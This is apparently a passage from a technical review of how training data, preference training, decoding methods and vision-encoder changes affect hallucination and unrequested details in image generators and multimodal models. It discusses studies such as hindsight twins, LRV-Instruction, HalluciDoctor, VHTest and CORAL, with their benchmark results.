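The other study, by Li and colleagues, explains how a generator picks up unrequested details such as the sunset behind the four brown monkeys. It builds on a method that Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *UniEvo-VL*, used to train a generator without any corrected pictures:

1. The generator draws a picture from the user's prompt.
2. A multimodal model, called the critic, checks the picture. If it finds a mistake, it rewrites the prompt to stress what went wrong.
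3. A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives the rewritten prompt. The generator being trained, called the student, receives the original one. Both predict how to remove noise from the same noisy picture.
4. Training moves the student's prediction towards the teacher's.

The student should learn to draw from a short prompt what the teacher draws from a more explicit one. On GenEval 2, Qwen-Image-2512's score for whole prompts went from 32.6 to 32.4 with the basic method. It reached 35.1 when Wu and colleagues kept only the rewritten prompts that led to a picture the critic accepted. Qwen-Image-2.1's score rose from 13.3 to 40.4, averaged over three runs. That gain is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues call Qwen-Image-2.1 the stronger model, yet it started about 19 points below Qwen-Image-2512. Training may have partly fixed whatever was lowering its initial score.

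The problem starts when the critic rewrites the prompt. The original prompt already says "four", so replacing the failed words with the right ones changes nothing. In all 1,341 usable first-round errors that Li and colleagues examined, the critic's correction was identical to the user's words. To produce a different prompt, the critic has to expand the original. Prompts with a median length of 10 words grew to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of the rewritten prompts included a background or lighting that the user hadn't mentioned.

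Four prompts show what the student learns from this:

- c is the user's prompt, "four brown monkeys".
- h describes the faulty picture in the user's style, "three brown monkeys".
- r is the critic's version, with four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset.
- r̃ is the critic's version with three monkeys on the same log at sunset.

Let v(p) be the teacher's prediction for prompt p. Ordinary self-teaching moves the student from v(c) towards v(r), and Li and colleagues split that change into three parts:

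v(r) − v(c) = [v(r) − v(r̃)] − [v(c) − v(h)] + [v(r̃) − v(h)]

Both v(r) − v(r̃) and v(c) − v(h) represent the change from three monkeys to four. They appear with opposite signs, so they tend to cancel. That leaves v(r̃) − v(h), the difference between three monkeys on a log at sunset and three monkeys with no setting. The student therefore learns mostly about the log and the sunset.

Li and colleagues measured these quantities on 1,146 failed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At high noise levels, where the layout forms, only 5.7% of the squared size of the full change lay in the direction of the correction, v(r) − v(r̃). At noise levels of 0.75 and above, the two versions of the correction also pointed in similar directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.72.

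The explanation fits the other two generators less well. For Qwen-Image-2512, the cosine never exceeded 0.35, so the corrections cancelled less, although scenery still dominated. For FLUX.2-klein, scenery dominated only when the picture was almost pure noise.

### Teaching only the difference

The solution is to have the critic write a template with a gap, such as "a family of ___ brown monkeys sitting on a mossy log at sunset". A program fills the gap once with "four" and once with "three". Li and colleagues call the resulting prompts hindsight twins. The student's target is

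v* = v(c) + λ · 2σ · [v(r) − v(r̃)]

where σ is the noise level and λ sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both prompts, so subtracting one prediction from the other largely removes them. The factor 2σ puts more weight on high noise levels. If the critic accepts a picture, the target is simply v(c), which helps preserve what the generator already does well. At the start of each round, the student becomes the new teacher.

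Changing "four" to "three" in a prompt also slightly changes the text encoder's vectors for "mossy log", so the scenery can differ even when the words describing it are the same. Li and colleagues therefore copy the vectors for the shared words from one prompt to the other. In a test on FLUX.2-klein with a critic that favoured sunsets, 62.3% of pictures had plain backgrounds with this step, compared with 14.9% without it.

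There are two simpler ways to form a pair. The mixed pair, v(r) − v(h), subtracts the user-style description of the error from the critic's full rewrite. This keeps the correction but also all the scenery. The short pair, v(c) − v(h), contains no scenery because it doesn't use the critic's rewrite.

### The sunset experiment

To test whether students learn a critic's taste, Li and colleagues told the critic to describe every scene as lit by warm, golden sunset light. This barely affected which errors it found, and on identical pictures it agreed with the ordinary critic on about 99% of decisions to accept or reject. After the students were trained, another multimodal model judged whether each test picture had sunset light. Each table cell gives the percentage of pictures that did, followed by the GenEval 2 score for whole prompts.

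| Training method | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Qwen-Image-2512 | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 / 19.6 | 1.4 / 31.8 | 2.7 / 23.5 |
| Ordinary self-teaching | 82.1 / 19.4 | 87.1 / 31.2 | 85.0 / 22.8 |
| Mixed pair | 99.6 / 16.0 | 98.6 / 37.6 | 89.9 / 26.7 |
| Hindsight twins | 2.4 / 30.2 | 1.2 / 49.3 | 2.1 / 25.4 |

The results are averages over three runs, and the differences in sunset light are far too large to be due to chance. A second model rated 12,000 of the pictures and agreed almost perfectly. Critics that favoured cold light or vintage film had similar effects. The GenEval 2 scores for Qwen-Image-2512 are a less reliable measure of general ability, because in this experiment the model trained on the same 800 prompts used in the test.

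Another experiment supports the explanation more directly. Li and colleagues put the scenery term, v(r̃) − v(h), back into the target for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at a quarter of the correction's strength. The share of pictures with sunset light rose from 2.4% to 95.4%, while the GenEval 2 score fell only from 30.2 to 28.2.

Asking the critic to write less did not solve the problem. Under rules that discouraged added details, ordinary self-teaching kept about as many plain backgrounds as the original model, but it scored only 20.1, compared with 21.4 with full rewrites. Hindsight twins also scored lower with shorter rewrites, so the extra description seems to help the teacher make the correction. When the instruction to favour sunsets was added to those rules, 75.5% of pictures still had sunset light, which is unsurprising because the two instructions conflict.

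### Results with an ordinary critic

A critic given no style instruction is closer to normal use. For this comparison, Li and colleagues trained on 400 GenEval 2 prompts and tested on the other 400. The table shows the scores for whole prompts at the end of training.

| Training method | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
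| Ordinary self-teaching | 34.8 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning on pictures from rewritten prompts | 38.6 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Short pair | 42.0 | 24.7 | 5.4 |
| Mixed pair | 41.9 | 28.5 | 22.4 |
| Hindsight twins | 44.7 | 27.5 | 26.3 |

A running average of the weights, which smooths out the last training steps, raised the hindsight-twin score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to 30.7, slightly above the mixed pair's 29.1 with the same averaging. On FLUX.2-klein, averaging put the mixed pair ahead, 27.3 to 25.4, although its runs varied more and the order reversed by the twelfth round. Hindsight twins clearly led in score only on Qwen-Image-2512, but their advantage in avoiding unrequested style is much more consistent.

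The critic and the main judge are both Qwen3-VL models, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score also rose sharply, from 35.4 to 47.9, with a judge from another model family. Li and colleagues report no human ratings of the images.

Fine-tuning on pictures from rewritten prompts is the closest of these methods to *DreamSync*. When a picture fails, the generator makes a new one from the critic's rewritten prompt. If the critic accepts the new picture, it becomes a training example for the user's original, shorter prompt. Only 7% to 15% of the new pictures passed. The training set also included pictures that the critic had accepted the first time.

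This method helped Qwen-Image-2512 but badly hurt FLUX.2-klein, whose score fell from 23.5 to 8.6. Automatic ratings of image quality also collapsed, which suggests that training harmed the model's general ability to draw, so added scenery is probably not the only cause. Li and colleagues did not measure how much scenery the method added. The FLUX.2-klein result comes from a single run, so it shows that training on filtered pictures can fail badly but not how often it does.

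The gains from hindsight twins varied by skill. On Qwen-Image-2512, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 89.8% on attributes and from 66.7% to 74.6% on counting, but only from 61.4% to 61.6% on positions. Changing a phrase such as "to the left of" probably gives the generator too little guidance about where to put things. Gains were also smaller on less artificial prompts. On OneIG-Bench, which the models had not trained on, the three generators improved by between 0.9 and 3.0 points.

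### Unrequested details that the score leaves out

The sunset experiment shows that training data can reduce prompt violations while adding things nobody requested. Training on the mixed pair raised Qwen-Image-2512's GenEval 2 score by almost 6 points, but it also raised the share of pictures with sunset light from 1.4% to 98.6%. On FLUX.2-klein, the mixed pair scored higher than hindsight twins, 26.7 to 25.4, although about nine in ten of its pictures had sunset light, so choosing a training method by this score would favor the one that added the sunsets.

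This can happen even when the critic has no special instruction. Under ordinary self-teaching with the ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures with a plain background fell from 62.2% to 48.2%, while the model's GenEval 2 score rose slightly. In one run with a version of the mixed pair, only 4.5% of the critic's rewritten prompts included warm light, but 25.9% of the generator's pictures ended up with sunset light.

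Consistent biases seem to do more harm here than random mistakes. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the critic's usable reports with reports about other pictures, the hindsight-twin score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell only from 30.9 to 28.4, with no increase in sunsets. Random errors partly cancel because they push the generator in different directions, whereas a bias toward sunsets always pushes it the same way. Betker and colleagues had the same concern about their captioning model in 2023.

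Hindsight twins also changed the style of the pictures. The share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures with plain backgrounds rose from 62.2% to 76.2%, and to 82.9% after nine rounds. Li and colleagues treat this as a good result, and a plain background does add fewer objects. But the prompts didn't specify plain backgrounds, and a user who types "four brown monkeys" might prefer a forest.

Li and colleagues checked for only four features: sunset light, cold light, vintage film and plain backgrounds. They could have missed other changes caused by training, such as a hat on every monkey. Researchers might find such unexpected changes by generating pictures from the same prompts and random starting noise before and after training, then comparing open-ended descriptions of them.

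## Better fine-tuning data for models that answer questions about images

Multimodal models learn to answer questions from instruction data, which pairs pictures with questions or requests and suitable answers. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists training data as one of the main causes of hallucinated answers. Most of the fixes described here date from 2023 and 2024. The models they improved and the scores they achieved are now outdated, but the studies still show which faults in the data matter and how easily a model can improve on one test without improving on others.

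### How instruction data teaches hallucination

LLaVA learned from about 158,000 examples that GPT-4 wrote using only captions and the positions of labelled objects, without seeing the pictures. GPT-4 sometimes guessed the missing details. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) checked the examples with an object detector and an image-matching model. They estimate that 28.1% of the sentences mention an absent object, 36.0% a false relation and 33.7% a false attribute.

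Models trained on such data make similar mistakes. After training on LLaVA's examples, MiniGPT-4 mentioned an object that was not there in 35.0% of its sentences about new pictures. The reported figure for the original MiniGPT-4 is 23.7%, apparently on the same measure.

The questions in early instruction data were also almost entirely about things in the picture, so "yes" was nearly always a safe answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Fine-Grained Hallucination by Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models with Caption Rewrites*, tested LLaVA and another open model, MultiModal-GPT, on POPE's popular set. Both were right on every question whose answer was "yes" and wrong on every question whose answer was "no", the same result as always answering "yes".

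Fine-tuning data also contained few examples of declining to answer. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, searched VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, for questions that at least one person had answered with a phrase such as "unknown" or "not sure". LLaVA-1.5 expressed uncertainty on 3.7% of these questions and GPT-4V on 42.0%.

### Questions that should get the answer "no"

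Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, introduced LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 instructions. GPT-4 wrote them from detailed labels and captions, again without seeing the pictures. Besides ordinary instructions, it wrote three kinds of misleading ones:

- **Absent things.** The instruction mentions an object, activity or interaction that isn't in the picture.
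- **Wrong attributes.** The object is in the picture, but the instruction describes it wrongly, for example by giving a woman the wrong clothes.
- **Wrong knowledge.** The instruction changes a fact from the caption, such as a name, date or event.

The researchers limited answers to 30 words because long answers gave GPT-4 more chances to invent details. Ten people checked 500 examples and found 85% of the answers acceptable. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 60,000 of its answers are faulty.

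Fine-tuning on equal numbers of ordinary and misleading instructions worked best, giving 92% accuracy on ordinary questions and more than 80% on misleading ones. With only ordinary instructions, accuracy on misleading questions was below 10%. With only misleading instructions, accuracy on ordinary questions was 10%.

The researchers tested the model mPLUG-Owl on POPE, which uses different questions, to see whether the gains carried over. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were random, from 57% to 73% when they were common ones, and from 60% to 65% when they were ones that often appear with something in the photograph. The model had apparently learned to reject objects that don't suit the scene, but it was not much better at checking for those that do. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) similarly attributes the benefit of LRV-Instruction to learning to answer "no"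 to misleading instructions.

Accuracy on GQA, a set of open-ended questions, also rose, from 41% to 64%. Answering "no" more often is unlikely to explain that gain. However, LRV-Instruction replaced LLaVA's examples in mPLUG-Owl's training, so some of the improvement may come from removing faulty data rather than adding misleading questions.

### Rewriting captions

ReCaption, by Wang and colleagues, needs far less data. ChatGPT extracts the nouns, verbs and adjectives from a good caption, then writes five new captions that contain them. The researchers did this for 500 pictures and trained four models on the results. They hoped that training on the same key words in varied sentences would strengthen the link between those words and the picture.

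The training data contained no yes-or-no questions, so an improvement on POPE, which asks only such questions, would show that the training carried over to a new type of question. LLaVA's accuracy on POPE rose from 50.0% to 61.9%, and the other three models gained between 2.4 and 12.4 percentage points. But judging by its precision and recall, LLaVA still answered "yes" to about 69% of the questions about absent objects.

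The researchers also wrote their own test, with 200 questions about attributes, behaviour and relations between objects in 50 photographs. All four models improved, but the scores are hard to interpret. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" should score 50%. LLaVA has a recall of 100%, a precision of 56.5% and a score of 56.8%, which suggests that the scoring left out some questions.

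Rewriting can also introduce errors. ChatGPT isn't given the picture, and a list of words doesn't show which words go together. It could turn "brown", "monkey", "green" and "branch" into a caption about a green monkey.

### Removing false statements

HalluciDoctor, the method of Yu and colleagues, cleans existing data instead:

1. A program splits each description into objects, attributes and relations.
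2. ChatGPT writes a question about each one.
3. Three multimodal models answer the question from the picture.
4. A language model scores how well each answer agrees with the description, from 0 to 1.
5. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT removes the statement and repairs the sentence.

This lowered the estimated share of LLaVA's training sentences that mention an absent object from 28.1% to 8.3%. The share with false relations fell only to 20.7%, and the share with false attributes to 17.1%. A false statement can stay in the data if all three checking models make the same mistake, and a true detail may be deleted if they all miss it.

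The researchers also added pictures that break up familiar combinations. If models tend to imagine cars wherever they see roads, the method edits a car into a scene where cars are rare but roads are common. It rates each object that might be in such a scene. For most objects, the formula reduces to

score = m / n

where m is how often the object appears with a road and n is how often it appears with a car. If cows appeared with roads 40 times and with cars twice, their score would be 20, so a scene with a cow would be a good place to add a car.

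The table shows the percentage of sentences with an absent object or a false attribute when two models described 500 new photographs.

| Training data | MiniGPT-4, objects | MiniGPT-4, attributes | mPLUG-Owl, objects | mPLUG-Owl, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's original examples | 35.0 | 26.3 | 32.6 | 29.1 |
| LRV-Instruction | 24.9 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| Cleaned examples | 19.6 | 21.9 | 22.2 | 24.2 |
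| Cleaned examples and edited pictures | 16.6 | 20.3 | 19.3 | 16.5 |

The researchers asked for descriptions of similar length, so shorter answers probably don't explain the improvement. Training on the cleaned data also raised both models' scores on MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions about perception and reasoning. This is modest evidence that the benefit extends to yes-or-no questions, since LLaVA's training examples are mostly longer answers.

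LRV-Instruction helped mPLUG-Owl much less here than on POPE, so learning to answer "no" may do little to improve free descriptions. But the comparison may be unfair, because the mPLUG-Owl that Yu and colleagues trained on LRV-Instruction scored 1,009 for perception on MME, while the one in the original LRV-Instruction paper scored 1,299.

### Learning to decline

To teach models to admit uncertainty, Cha and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn people's answers to 13,807 VQAv2 questions into replies such as "I don't know if the bird is female". They added these replies and an earlier instruction set of their own to LLaVA-1.5's training data. On similar questions from the same collection, the share of replies that expressed uncertainty rose from 3.7% to 83.7%.

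Some of those replies may have been unnecessary. One uncertain person was enough to include a question, even if most others agreed on an answer. For example, eight of the ten people asked whether the bird was female gave a definite answer, and six of them said "yes". Any reply containing a phrase such as "not sure" earned credit, and the researchers did not measure how often the model declined to answer questions it could have answered.

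The model's accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions fell from 75.0% to 69.5%, which suggests that it became too cautious, although the earlier instruction set accounts for 1.4 points of that loss. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.6% on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge.

On POPE's random set, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 85.1%, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 48.7% to 37.8%. If the correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions, the model missed about 27% of the objects that were present, up from 12%, and wrongly confirmed about 3% of the absent ones, down from 9%.

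HaloQuest's training set contains both questions that a model should reject or decline to answer and difficult questions that have an answer. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on VQAv2, then trained them further on VQAv2 and HaloQuest together. The table shows the models' accuracy. People marked the HaloQuest answers.

| Model | HaloQuest before (%) | HaloQuest after (%) | VQAv2 before (%) | VQAv2 after (%) |
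|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (8 billion parameters) | 11.2 | 33.9 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl (7 billion) | 9.7 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7 billion) | 10.5 | 26.6 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (13 billion) | 18.3 | 35.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

These models did not lose accuracy on ordinary questions, perhaps because their training data still included VQAv2 and had difficult questions with real answers. They also improved on HaloQuest's visually challenging questions, which a model can't get right by declining to answer. Fine-tuning raised BLIP-2's score from 26.8% to 38.3% on those questions and from 5.0% to 33.0% on questions with false premises.

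The models also improved on a version of POPE that uses Visual Genome photographs. MiniGPT-4's accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points on the three kinds of absent object, and mPLUG-Owl's by 6 to 14. These gains are better evidence than the HaloQuest scores because the photographs and the form of the questions differ from those in training.

### Fine-tuning on VHTest

Huang and colleagues used their benchmark, VHTest, to fine-tune LLaVA-1.5. They kept 120 questions from each of the eight modes for training (960 in all) and 30 from each for testing. To get a representative test set, they tried 100 random splits for each mode and chose the one on which the original model's accuracy was closest to its accuracy on all the questions.

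LLaVA-1.5's usual fine-tuning leaves the vision encoder frozen. The researchers trained the encoder along with the connector and language model, because hallucinations may come from faulty visual features. They went through the training questions once, which took 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

| Mode | Open questions, before | Open questions, after | Yes or no, before | Yes or no, after |
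|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.233 | 0.267 | 0.633 | 0.600 |
| Shape | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.423 | 0.538 |
| Colour | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.700 |
| Orientation | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| Text reading | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.433 | 0.467 |
| Size | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.567 | 0.700 |
| Position | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Counting | 0.200 | 0.267 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| Average | 0.229 | 0.296 | 0.557 | 0.588 |

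On open questions, the model went from about 55 correct answers out of 240 to 71. Position and shape account for 11 of the 16 additional correct answers. The gain on position, which the paper highlights, is six questions out of 30, and it disappears when the questions ask for "yes" or "no". On yes-or-no questions, the model did worse in three modes, by about one question each.

The overall gain could partly be luck. Treating the two results as separate samples gives an approximate 95% confidence interval of −1 to 15 percentage points for the gain. Comparing the answers question by question might narrow that range, but the paper reports only totals. The researchers also used the yes-or-no test questions to compare learning rates and training lengths. If they chose their settings based on those comparisons, the yes-or-no results are somewhat too favourable.

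Even if the gain is real, it may be specific to VHTest. For each mode, the training and test pictures came from the same image generator and the same written description of what misleads models, and the questions came from the same templates. The model could have learned the generator's style or the expected form of an answer.

On POPE, the only hallucination test in the experiment that was built differently, the average F1 fell from 85.9 to 84.8. On MME, perception rose from 1,531 to 1,557 out of 2,000 and reasoning fell from 295 to 288 out of 800. The experiment therefore shows that a model can train briefly on difficult generated pictures without losing much general ability, but not that it hallucinates less on other kinds of tests.

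### More versions of the same questions

VHExpansion, Liu and colleagues' method for making new test items automatically, can also produce training data. They expanded 200 benchmark questions into 4,000 examples by reversing the questions, making adversarial changes to the pictures, and having GPT-4o reword each question four times. In both conditions below, they mixed the examples with 4,000 from LLaVA-1.5's ordinary training data.

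The table shows symmetric accuracy, which requires correct answers to both a question and its reverse. MMVP is a benchmark of 300 questions about pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses.

| Test | Before | After training on the original questions | After training on the expanded set | Gain from the expanded set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 0.180 | 0.189 | 0.711 | 0.531 |
| MMVP | 0.207 | 0.172 | 0.343 | 0.136 |
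| VHTest | 0.206 | 0.208 | 0.225 | 0.019 |

The large gain on POPE is limited evidence that the model recognizes objects better, because the expanded training set gave it practice with the kinds of reversed questions and adversarially changed pictures used in the test. Learning to answer "Is there no dog?" would raise the score even if the model recognized dogs no better than before.

VHTest's more varied questions are harder to learn this way, and the score rose by less than two points, to 0.225. That is still below the 0.25 that a model could get by guessing "yes" half the time.

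The comparison also favours the expanded set because the original questions made up less than 5% of their training mix, while the expanded ones made up half of theirs. Repeating the original questions 20 times would have shown how much the new versions themselves contributed.

### Pairs of faithful and hallucinated answers

Newer work often uses preference data, which pairs a better and a worse answer to the same question. For a picture of three monkeys, "three monkeys" would be the preferred answer and "four monkeys" the rejected one. Ordinary fine-tuning only shows the model what to say, whereas a preference pair also shows it a mistake to avoid.

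The standard training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. If P is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer and P₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, the loss for one pair is

loss = −ln S(β · [ln(P(better) / P₀(better)) − ln(P(worse) / P₀(worse))])

where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and β controls how strongly the method responds to changes from the original model. Suppose β is 0.5, and training doubles the probability of "three monkeys" and halves that of "four monkeys". The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.41. DPO rewards a wider gap between the answers, so it can also reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely without making the better one more likely.

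Researchers obtain the worse answer in each training pair in several ways. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods that use GPT-4V to insert errors into correct answers, or that blur the picture so that the model relies on patterns learned in training. The method SENTINEL takes pairs from the model's own output, so the errors in them should be closer to those the model really makes. RLHF-V uses corrections that mark the faulty part of an answer, so that training can focus on the wrong words.

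*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) applies the idea to models that write out their reasoning before answering. It alters both the picture and the text to provoke hallucinations, on the grounds that bad answers are easier to obtain reliably than faultless ones. Training then covers the reasoning as well as the final answer. A possible weakness is that provoked mistakes may differ from those that ordinary questions cause.

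Some preference pairs are also too easy for a model to learn much from. *DA-DPO* (2026) uses existing vision-language models to estimate how hard each pair is and gives harder pairs more weight. When LLaVA-1.5 was tested on AMBER, a benchmark that checks free-form image descriptions for hallucinations, 35.7% of its descriptions contained a hallucination after ordinary DPO and 28.0% did with the new weights. AMBER is not made of preference pairs, so this is some evidence that the training helps beyond such pairs, although a model can also lower its rate by saying less. The paper reports that preference training reduced hallucination but somewhat weakened general abilities.

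*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) trains on 8,000 pairs that include both detailed descriptions and one-word answers, which could help the training work across different kinds of question. The paper retests competing preference methods under the same conditions and warns against directly comparing models built from different original models and training data. That warning applies to much of this research, where a better score may come from the new pairs, the new training method or a stronger original model.

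### Splitting pictures instead of training data

*Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Tian and Xie, September 2026) describes CORAL, a method that involves no training. While the model is answering, CORAL splits the visual input for a single picture into two copies, adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. The paper calls this "visual data splitting", where "data" means the visual input rather than training data.

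For each word in the answer, the method measures how much the model's score for that word falls with each noisy copy. If the two falls are a and b, it calculates

d = |a + b| − |a − b|

If the two scores fall by 2 and 1.5, d is 3, which suggests that the word depends on what the picture shows. If one score falls by 1 and the other rises by 0.8, d is −1.6, which looks more like noise.

The method then chooses a threshold s and keeps words with d of at least s. To estimate how many of these are hallucinated, it counts the words with d of −s or less, assuming that noise produces positive and negative values equally often. If 20 words have d of at least s and two have d of −s or less, the estimated false discovery rate is 2/20, or 10%, which is the target used in the experiments. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is only approximate for multimodal models, so the method does not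 guarantee that the target is met.

The experiments hardly test whether the method can enforce that target, because the three main models already had false discovery rates below 10% without it. On POPE's random set, CORAL lowered LLaVA-OneVision's rate from 9.4% to 6.9%.

The paper also reports that the share of real objects the model found rose from 75.4% to 91.4%. Another table shows recall, which should measure the same thing, rising from 88.1% to 94.9%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

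CORAL also raised scores on MME and on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, whereas Fazli and colleagues found no reliable general benefit from the six decoding-time methods they tested. VCD did badly in Fazli and colleagues' tests but improved the average POPE and MMBench scores in the CORAL paper. Different models, settings and tests may explain part of the difference.

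## Changes to model structure

Better answers in the training data help little if the vision encoder doesn't pass on the detail a question is about. An image generator has the same problem if its text encoder loses part of the prompt. Researchers have therefore tried changing the parts of these models and the connections between them. Only some studies train the old and new versions on the same data, which is necessary to show that a new structure helps.

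### Mixing two vision encoders

CLIP's vision encoder learned by matching pictures with captions, while DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used the differences between the two encoders to build the MMVP benchmark and then a remedy.

MMVP has 150 pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as nearly identical but DINOv2 does not. Each picture comes with a simple question, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs, and only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly.

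The researchers sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation and counting. Larger CLIP models with more training data improved on only two: colour and appearance, and state and condition. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. Nine patterns are a small sample for a correlation, but the result fits the idea that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models that use it.

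The simplest remedy adds the two encoders' features together before they reach the connector:

f = α·f_CLIP + (1 − α)·f_DINOv2

As DINOv2's share rose to 75%, LLaVA did better on MMVP but worse at following instructions. At 87.5%, its ability to follow instructions dropped sharply. The other remedy keeps both sets of visual tokens and interleaves them, so that tokens from both encoders describe each part of the picture. This raised the MMVP score by 10.7 percentage points without weakening instruction following, but it requires running a second encoder and gives the language model more visual tokens to process.

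All versions used LLaVA's usual training setup, so better instruction data can't explain the gain. But CLIP and DINOv2 had learned from different images. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) removes that difference by training both kinds of encoder with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. It found that learning from language changes what an encoder represents.

### Degrading and replacing the encoder

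If poor visual features cause hallucinated answers, worse features should produce more hallucinations. *Beyond Language Priors* tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE by degrading the images and comparing encoders.

| Condition | Average accuracy on POPE (%) |
|---|---|
| Noise added to the picture | 73.9 |
| Picture reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1 |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2 |
| No change (CLIP ViT-L/14) | 84.2 |
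| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4 |

Accuracy fell with every degradation and rose with the stronger encoder, so visual features affect the answers. The test doesn't show how many ordinary mistakes those features cause. The stronger encoder cut the error rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, about one seventh. The remaining errors could come from the language model's priors or from weaknesses that both encoders share.

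Adding noise or shrinking the picture doesn't change the model or its training, so those results are easy to interpret. The result of replacing CLIP with SigLIP is harder to interpret because the encoders differ in training data and method as well as size. A new encoder also needs a newly trained connector, and the paper doesn't describe that training. All five results come from one old model with 7 billion parameters, so a current model might gain less.

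It is also hard to predict which encoder will be stronger. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three small language models, trained all 210 combinations on the same data, and averaged each combination's scores on 11 benchmarks. An encoder's ability to classify pictures by itself predicted this average only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.60.

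A better predictor was whether the encoder and the language model find the same things similar. For each picture i, a program finds the k most similar pictures according to the encoder, N_v(i), and the k most similar captions according to the language model, N_t(i). The score is the average overlap:

S = (1/n) · Σ |N_v(i) ∩ N_t(i)| / k

When k is 10, a picture with four matching neighbours contributes 0.4. After adjustments to the similarity measure, this score had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 with the benchmark average. The best encoder may therefore depend partly on the language model that uses it.

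*Beyond Language Priors* also proposes a remedy, adversarial contrastive fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights but not its structure:

1. A program takes a COCO photograph about which the model answers correctly and searches for a small change to the pixels that makes the answer wrong.
2. The original and altered photographs form a pair that differs only in this change.
3. Training brings the original's vector closer to the vector of the matching text and pushes the altered one's away.

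If s⁺ and s⁻ are the two photographs' cosine similarities to the text, the loss for this step is

loss = −ln[e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ))]

with τ = 0.05. If the similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the loss is 0.31. Widening the gap to 0.10 lowers it to 0.13. The ordinary loss for writing the correct answer stays in the training objective, to preserve the model's other abilities.

With 6,000 training examples, average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. Four other training methods, including ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, reached 84.8% to 85.6% with the same model, data and budget. This is good evidence that the method improves accuracy on POPE, although the training photographs and POPE's both come from COCO.

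The benefit was smaller elsewhere. The share of free-form descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 50.8% to 49.4%. On 1,000 counting questions, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Separate experts for objects, attributes and relations

*PLANE* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps CLIP's encoder and adds three specialised versions of it. Detailed captions could teach CLIP to represent more of a picture, but its text encoder accepts only 77 tokens. The researchers therefore used ChatGPT to split long captions into short ones about objects, attributes or relations, and to write false versions, for example changing a wooden spoon into a glass one. They then trained separate LoRA matrices on each type of caption, producing three "experts" that share CLIP's original weights.

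The original encoder and all three experts process each picture. A small network called a gate then uses the question to decide how to combine their features. For each visual token, the result is

f = g₀·z₀ + g₁·z₁ + g₂·z₂ + g₃·z₃

where z₀ comes from the original encoder, the other three come from the experts, and the weights g add up to 1. A question about the colour of some monkeys could give most of the weight to the attribute expert. The researchers trained the gate in LLaVA-1.5 on LRV-Instruction, then added the whole module to other models with CLIP encoders without further training.

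To measure the effect on free descriptions, they built a benchmark called GIFT. It has 206 pictures, for which people wrote 2,120 short statements about objects, attributes and relations. A program splits a model's description into similar statements, and a judge based on Llama 3 decides which are false. The two scores are

hallucination rate = false statements / all statements in the descriptions

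coverage = true statements in the descriptions / statements written by people

Coverage helps identify models that avoid mistakes by saying less. QwenVL had the lowest hallucination rate of the models tested, 14.3%, but its coverage was only 21.4%. GPT-4V had a hallucination rate of 20.9% and coverage of 81.1%. However, the formula doesn't account for which of the human statements a description covers, so a true but trivial statement also counts.

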